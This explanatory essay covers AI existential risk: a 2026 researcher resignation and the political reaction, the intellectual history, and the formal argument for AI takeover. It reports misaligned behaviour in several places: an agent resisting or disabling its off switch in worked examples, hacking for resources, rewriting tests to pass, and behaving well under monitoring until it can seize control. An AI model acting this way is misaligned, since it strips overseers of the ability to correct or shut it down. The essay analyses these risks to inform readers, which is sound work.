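# Why leading scientists and technologists take AI existential risk seriously although it resembles science fiction

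## What the warning says and who has made it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems will cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects. Novelists and playwrights have imagined versions of it since the nineteenth century, and mathematicians have argued since the 1950s that it could really happen. For most of that time, few people took an interest in it. The United States Congress took up the issue in September 2026, after a young researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic and publicly explained why.

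### September 2026

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old AI researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a language model first learns from an enormous body of text. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

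Newspapers repeated Coxon's statement that the developers of AI "earnestly believe" their technology could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". Coxon was describing the beliefs of colleagues, so the statement is good evidence of what people in the laboratories think, but only indirect evidence of what AI will do. Coxon added that executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private, a claim that outsiders cannot check.

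In the passages that appear in CTech's *Gambling with our lives*, Coxon wrote that many staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said those at Anthropic understand the stakes well but believe that no one else will act responsibly, so they must get there first. He thought no private company should take that gamble. He hoped that governments and the leading companies could agree to slow down, and said that preventing a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

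Some readers took more from Coxon's thread than it said. He called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure on it, but he did not call it fake, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He did not accuse Anthropic of a particular lapse either. In an interview for Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he said he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that a company under pressure would cut corners later. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had little to gain from talking up their value, though he still held shares in OpenAI.

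Evan Hubinger's reply contributed at least as much to the story as the resignation did. Hubinger, who was not resigning, leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. He wrote that Coxon was correct, that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He also said he believed Anthropic was trying its best.

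Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement, which he did not present as the output of a model or as his employer's position, and a little over 10% still leaves survival much more likely. His deadline also differs from Coxon's. "By the end of the decade" means within about four years, while "within the next decade" runs to 2036. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) merged the two deadlines in its opening line, which said that three Anthropic researchers were warning of destruction "this decade". The article also made clear that none of the three was describing an imminent threat. They feared systems that keep improving, soon begin to improve themselves, and then become much harder to predict or control.

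The third researcher was Samuel Marks, another team leader at Anthropic, who wrote in a personal capacity. Marks said that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within a few years, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

Other well-known people have given numbers of similar size, and reporters often list them side by side. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) put Hubinger's estimate next to 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, up to 20% from Elon Musk, and 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. These estimates refer to different events. Hinton's is for human extinction, while Amodei's is for things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes well short of extinction. Axios noted that inside a laboratory, a figure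 of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. People outside hear it as they would a 10% risk quoted by an aircraft engineer.

### The reaction in Washington

The political argument had begun before Coxon's posts. Five days earlier, on 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, had announced a bill to ban superintelligence. The press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cited the summer's incidents, in which models belonging to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken into other companies' systems.

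Through the posts, the warning reached Congress. Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that within three days dozens of members, mostly Democrats with a handful of Republicans, had called for urgent action. Representative Ted Lieu promoted a bipartisan bill to require a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems. Senator Ruben Gallego wanted a select committee. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session, while her Texas colleague Nathaniel Moran wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and urged prudence. House leaders did not show the same urgency; Speaker Mike Johnson was preparing a vote on a narrow bill about data centres. One senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

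President Donald Trump was blunter when asked on 10 September about the danger of extinction. He replied, "No, I don't have any" concerns, and said he worried instead about losing the AI race, according to *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026). The Express Tribune's *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe* (2026) reports that a few days later he called the concerns part of a "sick conspiracy". Yet he did not doubt that the technology was powerful. At the United Nations that month he said that whoever wins "superintelligence" wins, and that he preferred this name to AI because the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake".

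Sanders and Casar published their bill on 23 September. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee that month and has not moved since. On 2 December Sanders told the Senate that AI was "a national emergency", though the phrase had no legal force because only the president can declare a national emergency. *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he plans to bring the bill back in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. In the speech, Sanders allowed that the experts' fears might be "misplaced" but said he would "rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*).

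### What the terms mean

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems, not people, hold decisive control over the future, against human wishes. It differs from extinction, though the two are often mentioned together. People might live for a long time under the control of machines, which would still be an existential catastrophe on the definition above if they could never regain control and had lost most of what they might have achieved. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in the same week as Coxon's resignation, distinguished between the two. He wrote that if people build superintelligence without better alignment, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it", and that in that case most people "could die".

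Superintelligence has a looser meaning in Congress than among researchers. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines it to include systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, as well as any system able to plan and carry out the "disempowerment of humanity". The first part could cover a machine no better than a competent person at many kinds of work, whereas Hubinger and Christiano mean something much more capable.

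An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking many actions in sequence with little supervision. A simple chatbot answers a question and stops, but an agent asked to repair a program reads the code, changes it, runs it, studies the errors and tries again, perhaps for hours, without anyone approving each step. The distinction matters because a system that only answers questions has few ways to take control of anything, except through the people who follow its advice.

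Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intend. It can arise without malice, because developers do not write out a model's behaviour line by line. Marks wrote in his thread that developers cannot "program" an AI to behave as they would like, the way they can with traditional software. They train it, and he described the available techniques as "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". For example, a company that wants working programs might reward a coding agent each time its program passes a set of tests. The agent may learn to get the tests passed by any means, including rewriting them.

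All of this concerns loss of control, which people often confuse with misuse. In misuse, someone uses an AI system to cause harm deliberately, as when a terrorist designs a virus with it or a government uses it to crush its opponents, and the system may be doing exactly what its user asks. In a loss of control, nobody wants the outcome. Either could be large enough to count as existential, and people who speak of "doom" usually mean both, but the remedies differ. Keeping AI systems away from people who would misuse them does nothing about a system that pursues the wrong goal on its own. The comparison with science fiction also applies mostly to loss of control, since terrorists and hostile governments already exist.

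### Where the idea comes from

Researchers had resigned over safety and signed public warnings for years before Coxon's exit. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) asked why news of his exit spread when news of so many others had not. The idea that AI could threaten human existence is far older than the AI companies, and both fiction writers and scientists passed it down.

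In fiction, the warning goes back at least to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which a society has destroyed its advanced machines for fear that they would evolve and supplant people. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", ends with artificial workers rising up and killing almost everyone. In Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the ship's computer HAL kills astronauts who plan to disconnect it. In *The Terminator* (1984), the film sceptics usually have in mind, a military computer network called Skynet judges all people to be a threat and starts a nuclear war.

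Scientists began making the warning a generation after Čapek. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, argued in a 1951 lecture, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip human powers, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. At some stage, he said, "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, raised a different worry in the journal *Science* in 1960. He argued that machines may act too fast for their operators to step in, so people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Decades later, this problem came to be called misalignment.

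I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, completed the argument in 1965. He argued that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that surpassed every human at such work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. When Coxon wrote of "self-improving superintelligence", he was using Good's idea.

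The scientists' warnings and the fiction were never wholly separate. Turing named *Erewhon* in the sentence where he predicted that machines would take control, Wiener used the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, and Good, who later advised Kubrick on *2001*, remarked in his essay that "it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously". A critic can fairly say that these scientists had read the stories, but each also gave a reason for his warning that readers can assess without knowing the fiction.

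### The statements of 2023 and 2025

For decades few working scientists took up these arguments in public. That changed in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories held that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ...". Hinton signed, as did Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with him. So did the heads of the leading AI companies: Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Hundreds of professors added their names, along with Bill Gates, the astronomer Martin Rees and Lieu, the congressman with the kill-switch bill. The statement's brevity was part of its appeal, because people could sign it while disagreeing about how the danger would arise, how likely it was and what anyone should do.

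The statement of October 2025 went much further. In it, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that the physicist Max Tegmark helped to found, called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be developed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Hinton and Bengio signed again, as did people from across public life, including Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the former national security adviser Susan Rice, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, clergy of several faiths, and Mike Mullen, once the highest-ranking American military officer. More than 100,000 people eventually signed, but Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not.

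Many of their employees have since moved closer to the position of the 2025 text. In July 2026, more than 1,300 staff at the leading companies signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

Some people think the warning is sound. They can think so without believing that catastrophe is likely, as long as they find the reasoning good enough, and the stakes high enough, to justify acting now. Others find the scenario implausible. They think it misjudges what intelligence is or what machines can do, and that people find it compelling because of films. Other critics argue that the story serves those who tell it. In September, Axios summarised the argument that Anthropic and OpenAI talk up the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation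 that only the biggest firms could cope with. A critic can hold both objections, but they need different evidence, because the warning could be true even if a company profits from it, and a sincere researcher like Coxon could still be wrong.

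## The argument that AI could take control

Most of the argument for taking AI takeover seriously is older than today's language models, and it does not depend on any particular machine. Writers divide it up in different ways, but it comes down to five premises:

1. People will build AI agents that plan well and outperform the best humans at work that brings power, such as research, strategy, hacking and persuasion.
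2. Some of these agents will pursue goals that differ from what their makers intended.
3. Most goals give an agent reason to avoid shutdown and to gain resources.
4. When an agent's aims conflict with people's, the more capable side can usually get its way.
5. People may notice the problem, or act on it, too late to correct it.

If all five premises are true, AI systems could take control and keep it. The argument does not show that they will, because nearly every step is qualified by words like "some", "most" or "may". Critics also reject several of the premises outright.

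None of the premises is about consciousness. In 2026 the host of a World Economic Forum podcast suggested to Yoshua Bengio that a computer that tries to preserve itself sounds like HAL in *2001* and must have some kind of awareness. Bengio saw no need to invoke consciousness, which scientists do not know how to test for. His argument requires only that the systems have goals.

The argument does not assume malice either. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, trace the danger to "an optimization process more intelligent than the humans who specified its objectives". The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, adds that a system could harm people without hating them, perhaps only because they threaten its objective or compete with it for resources.

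The agent doesn't need a robot body either. With an internet connection, it could break into computers, move money, hire people and persuade them. Carlsmith thinks it might even gain most of its power peacefully, by selling services that people want. Automated factories and drones would make it easier for the agent to take control.

### Intelligence and goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) set out the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at working out how to achieve things, and a final goal is whatever the agent pursues for its own sake. The thesis is the usual reply to the objection that a machine clever enough to take over the world would be wise enough not to. Carlsmith illustrates it with a program whose makers want it to lose at chess. As the program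 becomes more capable, it gets better at losing, and it does not start to see that it ought to win, or to relieve poverty, even if it learns exactly what people mean by "ought".

The orthogonality thesis only concerns what is possible. Intelligent systems might still turn out decent in practice, a point that Carlsmith first heard from the philosopher David Chalmers. The thesis is therefore a reason not to assume that intelligence will bring good goals, but it gives no reason to expect bad ones.

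That reason has to come from developers training AI systems instead of programming them line by line. On the podcast, Bengio compared this to raising a tiger cub, which may grow up friendly or dangerous. Developers also give their systems written instructions, but instructions can conflict. If an owner tells an agent to make a lot of money and also to obey the law, nobody can be sure which instruction it will follow when it can't follow both.

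A misaligned AI system competently does something that nobody wanted it to do. Carlsmith compares it to an employee who steals from the company. A trading system that loses money because it misjudged a share price is incompetent rather than misaligned, like an employee who gives a bad presentation.

### Why different goals lead to the same means

An AI can have a wrong goal without being very dangerous. Carlsmith imagines software that runs an electrical grid and, during certain storms, sends power to only one of two towns. This could badly harm the other town, but it would not threaten humanity's future. The argument that misaligned AI could take control therefore also needs a reason to expect that misaligned agents will seek power.

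The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, offered one. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His example, in a 2008 conference talk that Omohundro (2009) published as *AGI-08 Talk*, was a robot built to play chess and given no fear of death or love of power. The robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so if it plans ahead, it has reason to prevent that. More computing power would help it play better, so it has reason to acquire more machines, if necessary by breaking into them. A future version of the robot with some other goal would neglect chess, so it also has reason to protect its goal from changes.

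Omohundro allowed for exceptions. For example, an agent in conflict with others might benefit from changing its own goals to value retaliation and letting its rivals know. But he thought it hopeless to block a powerful system's access to its own code, because the system would treat the barrier as another problem to solve.

Bostrom stated the idea in general form as the instrumental convergence thesis. Some means, such as survival and resources, raise the chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many kinds of intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

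Carlsmith stresses that this is an empirical claim, which could turn out false for the systems people build. The grid software might plan cleverly to favour one town without ever considering a plan to seize control. Developers might even produce this habit unintentionally, because they will penalise power-seeking whenever they see it in training. That would be very good news, but it requires a system to ignore all such plans even though it understands how to gain control and would benefit from having it.

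### A decision about an off switch

Suppose an agent plans by scoring outcomes, with 1 for finishing its task and 0 for failing. There is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off before it finishes, so if it does nothing, its expected score is 0.90. It can also disable the switch, which is sure to work but takes time and effort that lower its score by 0.02, leaving 0.98. The agent therefore disables the switch, even though it gives survival no value of its own, because being switched off would stop it from finishing the task.

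The agent will disable the switch whenever it would lose less by doing so than it expects to lose by leaving the switch alone. If disabling the switch meant losing 0.15, the agent would be left with 0.85 and would do better to leave it alone. Monitoring can have the same effect. If there is more than an 8% chance that people would catch the agent tampering and shut it down at once, it does better to leave the switch alone.

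This protection lasts only while the agent expects people to catch it. Carlsmith points out that a misaligned agent with long-term aims might therefore behave well for a long time after its release, then stop when its odds of success improve.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The chess robot and the off switch are hand-picked cases. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) looked for a more general result. They used Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model in which an agent moves between states. The agent's actions, and sometimes chance, determine which state comes next, and a reward function gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

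They defined the power of a state as the agent's ability to achieve a range of goals from there:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

*V\** is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state *s*, and *R(s)* is the reward for being in *s*, which the agent cannot affect. 𝔼 is the average over many possible reward functions, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

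The central theorems use a counting argument. Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown, which leaves it in one final state forever, or stay on and settle in any of three others. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these four final states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them, and in the other 18 the optimal policy is to stay on.

Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this. Under certain conditions, if one branch contains a copy of all the options on another, at least as many reorderings of any reward function favour the larger branch as favour the smaller. They applied this result to the video game Pac-Man. When a ghost catches the player, the game ends in a single final state, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of others. So most reward functions make it optimal to avoid the ghost, including those that have nothing to do with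 the game's score.

In this result, the tendency to seek power comes from the layout of the environment, where a machine has fewer options when it is off than when it is on. The mathematics includes nothing like an instinct, which counters the criticism that the fear of power-seeking machines just projects human instincts onto them.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves less about real AI systems, because its theorems cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, and trained systems are rarely optimal in complicated settings. Its claim about "most" reward functions also counts every reordering of the rewards equally, whereas developers choose rewards with some care. Turner and colleagues acknowledged both points. They expected their main conclusions to carry over to more realistic cases but did not prove it, and they had no formal account of when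 an agent that gains power takes it away from others.

Even in the model, seeking power is not always optimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a small environment in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. When rewards are drawn at random, the action that leads to more power is optimal only a third of the time, because it is a detour for most goals.

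### An agent that is unsure what people want

The agent that disabled its switch was certain about its goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that uncertainty can lead an agent to leave its switch working. In the paper, a robot wants whatever is best for a particular person, but only the person knows whether the robot's plan is good or bad. The robot can go ahead without asking, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait, giving the person a chance to switch it off.

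Suppose that in the earlier example the agent instead assigns a 90% chance to the task being worth 1 to the person, and a 10% chance to it doing harm worth −1. If the agent disables the switch and goes ahead, its expected value is 0.90 − 0.10 − 0.02, or 0.78. If it leaves the switch alone, and the person uses it only when the task would do harm, its expected value is 0.90. The chance of shutdown is still 10%, but the agent now does better to allow it, because the person's use of the switch shows that the task would do harm.

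Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the person always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse, and it is better if the robot thinks its plan could be either good or bad.

People do not always choose correctly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue, for example, that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. In the numerical example, if the person chooses wrongly in a fraction *e* of cases, waiting is worth 0.90 − *e*. Once the person errs more than 12% of the time, the agent again does better to disable the switch.

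Developers cannot simply keep making the agent more uncertain, because an agent that knows too little about what people want is not very useful. The model also assumes that the agent can learn about the person's wishes only from the off switch. If the agent had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what the person wants, and then decide for itself.

Later researchers relaxed some of the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of belief and human error, on the grounds that the original paper's assumptions about both are typically unrealistic. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) modelled a person with limited powers of reasoning and confirmed that an agent will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants. That uncertainty may not be enough to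 make the agent leave the switch alone.

The hardest assumption to satisfy is that the robot aims at the person's good. Developers would have to train that aim into a real system, and Bengio says nobody yet knows how to make sure AI systems follow instructions.

### Hinton's carbon dioxide example

In a September 2026 interview with the *Atlantic*, Geoffrey Hinton imagined people telling an AI to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. He said that a moderately intelligent agent would decide that the best way was to get rid of people. A "really smart" one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide because they wanted a better world to live in, and that getting rid of them "isn't probably what they intended" (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*).

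Hinton thus accepts a common objection to such stories, that a superintelligence could hardly misread a plain request. He expects trouble anyway, because a system can understand what people meant without caring about it. If AI systems' main concern were human well-being, he said, making them more intelligent might make people safer, but at present "their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them". Such a system has reason to keep itself running until the job is done. It may also take control from people simply "because that's the way to get stuff done".

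The example depends on the assignment differing from what people intended by it. A system whose goal was to do what people meant would take into account that they did not want to lose control either. Hinton's worry applies to systems that pursue the assignment more strongly than the intention, and whether developers will build such systems is again the question of alignment.

### Whether people could correct it in time

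Even an agent that seeks power may not get it. To argue that AI could gain power over humans, some writers compare humans to chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on a more intelligent species. Carlsmith calls the comparison suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled them. People will also shape the AI systems they build, whereas chimpanzees had no say in how humans evolved.

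Carlsmith lists other obstacles. An AI that outperforms any individual expert may still lose to governments and companies with AI systems of their own. Chips and laboratories are expensive and hard to hide. He thinks it plausible that people would see increasingly severe failures, such as AI systems stealing money or seizing infrastructure, and would contain them. Recalls, new laws and international agreements might follow. Countries have shown somewhat similar restraint before, by cutting back on nuclear power after accidents and holding off from cloning humans.

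Correction could still fail if AI systems take over the work of improving AI, because their abilities may then grow faster than people can learn from each failure. It could also fail if safer methods are so costly that cautious developers fall behind reckless ones. Bengio added that if a system had copied itself onto many computers, "we could not just pull the plug".

### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith assigned probabilities to the six premises of one version of the argument, which covers the period up to 2070. It concerns systems that can make strategic plans and that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, so they need not be superintelligent. Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true, so he can multiply them. The last column shows, for each premise, what the total would become if that premise were certain and the other probabilities stayed the same.

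| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Total if certain |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 7.9% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 6.4% |
| It is much harder to build ones that will not seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 12.8% |
| Some of them seek power and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 7.9% |
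| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 12.8% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% |

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. His note gives only the new total, but small changes to the individual probabilities would be enough to reach it. For example, someone who became sure that developers could build these systems and would have strong reasons to do so, but kept the other four probabilities the same, would arrive at 9.9%.

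The two premises at 40%, how hard alignment is and whether a damaging failure would grow into a total one, affect the overall probability most. If both were certain, the overall probability would be 32%. If both were at 10%, it would be about 0.3%. So two people can agree that powerful AI agents are coming and still give estimates of the danger that differ a hundredfold.

Carlsmith's revised figure looks like Hubinger's, but it is for a permanent loss of control by 2070, not for extinction within a decade.

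Carlsmith distrusts the precision of his estimate. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he wrote that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. Splitting an argument into many steps can push the answer down, because people hesitate to call any single step nearly certain. The estimate also leaves out catastrophes that happen in other ways. But it could be too high as well. He felt that such specific visions of the future usually turn out wrong, and most of the people he discussed the subject with were friends and colleagues already worried about it.

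## What changed the minds of AI pioneers and other scientists

Most of the people who built today's AI could have known the argument for AI takeover long before they acted on it. Yoshua Bengio read a draft of Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019), which explains the argument at length, and continued his research as before. Geoffrey Hinton worked on neural networks for half a century before he began warning about them in public.

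Of the AI pioneers and other scientists who now worry, some cite a theoretical argument, many cite their surprise at how fast AI has improved, and a few cite things they learned inside AI companies. Outsiders can examine the arguments and measure much of the progress, but they mostly have to take the inside knowledge on trust, as with Jacob Coxon's remark about how executives talk in private.

### Four scientists and a film

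In May 2014, when the Hollywood film *Transcendence*, about a superintelligent machine, was in cinemas, Stephen Hawking wrote a newspaper article with Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. In *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, they admitted that it was "tempting to dismiss the notion of highly intelligent machines as mere science fiction", but warned that doing so could be "our worst mistake in history".

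Their main reason was that no physical law stops particles from forming arrangements that compute better than those in a human brain, so there is no reason to think that human intelligence is the limit. They also cited I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. The resulting machines might beat financial markets, outwit political leaders, or invent weapons that people could not understand. They wrote that the effects of AI depend in the short term on who controls it, and in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all".

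The point about physics is hard to dispute, but it shows only that superintelligence is possible, not when it might arrive. The article also did not explain why such a machine would act against people's wishes. The four cited self-driving cars, a computer that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and Siri as evidence of rapid progress. A reader in 2014 could reasonably have thought that all of these were a long way from a machine that outwits governments.

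They also compared the world's attitude to AI with hearing that a superior alien civilisation will arrive in a few decades and just promising to leave the lights on, which people would not do. The comparison works for someone who already believes that superintelligence is coming, which most sceptics doubted.

Later that year, in remarks quoted by Imperial College London, Hawking added that people could not compete with a self-improving AI because biological evolution is slow.

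### Why Hinton thinks digital networks may learn better

When Hinton saw *The Terminator* in the 1980s, it did not bother him that Skynet was a neural network, the kind of system he was trying to build. He was pleased that someone had portrayed the technology as promising (Rothman, *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, 2023). He used to think that superintelligence could take up to a century (University of Oxford, *Romanes Lecture*, 2024). By May 2023 he had left Google and was telling interviewers, "I have suddenly switched my views" (Fortune, 2023).

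ChatGPT was part of the reason Hinton changed his mind. He had answered an interview request from Fox News with "Fox News is an oxy moron", and when he asked the chatbot to explain the joke, its answers astonished him. It first replied that he was calling Fox fake news. When he pointed out the space before "moron", it added that he was comparing the channel to OxyContin, an addictive drug.

The other part was an argument about hardware. A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its artificial neurons affect one another. Hinton's argument runs as follows:

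1. A digital computer keeps software separate from hardware, so anyone with the weights can run exactly the same network on another machine.
2. Developers can therefore run thousands of identical copies and give each one different data.
3. Each copy works out how its weights should change to absorb the data it has seen.
4. The copies exchange these proposed changes and all adopt the average, so each one gains from what the others saw.

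Suppose a weight is 0.50 in two copies of a network. One copy trains on legal texts, which would raise the weight by 0.04, while the other trains on chemistry texts, which would lower it by 0.02. The average change is +0.01, so both copies set the weight to 0.51. Copies of a large network do this for all their weights at once.

No two brains have the same wiring, so the connection strengths in one would be useless in another. People therefore have to put what they know into words, and the listener has to work out what to learn from them. In Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Hinton gives the example of the "long, painful process" of teaching someone quantum mechanics.

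Copies of a neural network can share what they learn far faster than people can. In an interview in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton said that copies of a network with a trillion connections exchange something like a trillion bits when they average their weights. He puts a sentence at roughly 100 bits, according to Stellar Moments, a website that summarises his talks. Bengio puts speech at 39 bits per second, and at that rate a person would have to talk non-stop for about 800 years to convey a trillion bits. Hinton's estimates of how much more efficient digital sharing is vary from talk to talk, from "millions" of times to "billions".

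In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton (2023) notes that digital computers need a lot of energy and very precise manufacturing to have these advantages. A machine that exploited the quirks of its own hardware, as a brain does, could run on far less power. But its knowledge would be tied to that hardware, so it could not share that knowledge by copying it to other machines.

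Hinton also told the CBS interviewer Scott Pelley, in an exchange that Digital Scholarship reproduces, that the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections, compared with about 100 trillion in the human brain. Yet a chatbot holds far more knowledge than any one person, which suggested to him that it has "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections".

### Which parts are contested

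Networks can share weights. Developers routinely train large models on many machines at once and combine the results, but people disagree about how much follows from this.

Bits are a poor measure of knowledge. Much of what the copies exchange may be repetitive or useless, while a short sentence can teach a lot to someone who already knows the subject. This weakens Hinton's ratios, but his point still holds. If only one bit in a thousand were useful, the copies would still exchange ten million times as many useful bits as a 100-bit sentence contains.

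Copies of a model also share what they learn mainly during training. Hinton said in 2023 that "whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it", but that year's chatbots did not change their weights while talking to users. Information from one copy's conversation reached the others only if developers used it in later training.

The comparison of sizes is weaker. *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* says that each connection in a brain is probably considerably more complex than one in a neural network, though its author claims no expertise in neuroscience. If so, the brain has even more capacity than Hinton's figures imply, which makes it more surprising that language models remember so many more facts. But a brain also has to see, move and keep a body alive, and a language model may know more because it has read far more than anyone could in a lifetime. Children learn to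 speak from a tiny fraction of the words that a language model needs, so by that measure people are still better learners.

Critics also deny that the models understand anything. Hinton replies to people who call them "glorified autocomplete" that nobody could predict the next word really well without understanding the text. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disagrees. After Hinton said in 2026 that companies were creating new "beings", Marcus answered that they were creating "interactive fiction" that predicts the language of real beings. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, thinks much of the urgency disappears if Marcus is right. His conclusion seems too strong, since a system can plan and act effectively whether or not it has an inner life.

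Better learning does not by itself give a machine a reason to take control, so Hinton relies on instrumental convergence to explain why it might. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, expects people to be able to make machines do what they want because people build them. Hinton described this disagreement in an interview (Galanos and Hinton, 2024), where he called it "improbable, but maybe possible" that people could keep superintelligent beings under control. He said he had talked so much about the existential threat because many people were calling it "just science fiction", whereas AI's other dangers were already recognised.

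### Bengio and the surprise of ChatGPT

Bengio first looked for ChatGPT's failures. The ones he found seemed to confirm that it was a long way from deliberate reasoning, which he had spent years trying to build into neural networks. Within a month or two he was more impressed. ChatGPT had largely mastered language, which he had not expected, and its successor GPT-4 reasoned even better. In August 2023, he explained in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he was struck that the improvement had probably come from more computing power and more or better training, without any new principle.

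Yoshua Bengio had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but he revised his estimate to 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. Geoffrey Hinton's argument that digital systems can copy what they learn to one another made this prospect more alarming, because a system that matched people in basic abilities would surpass them through speed and sharing alone.

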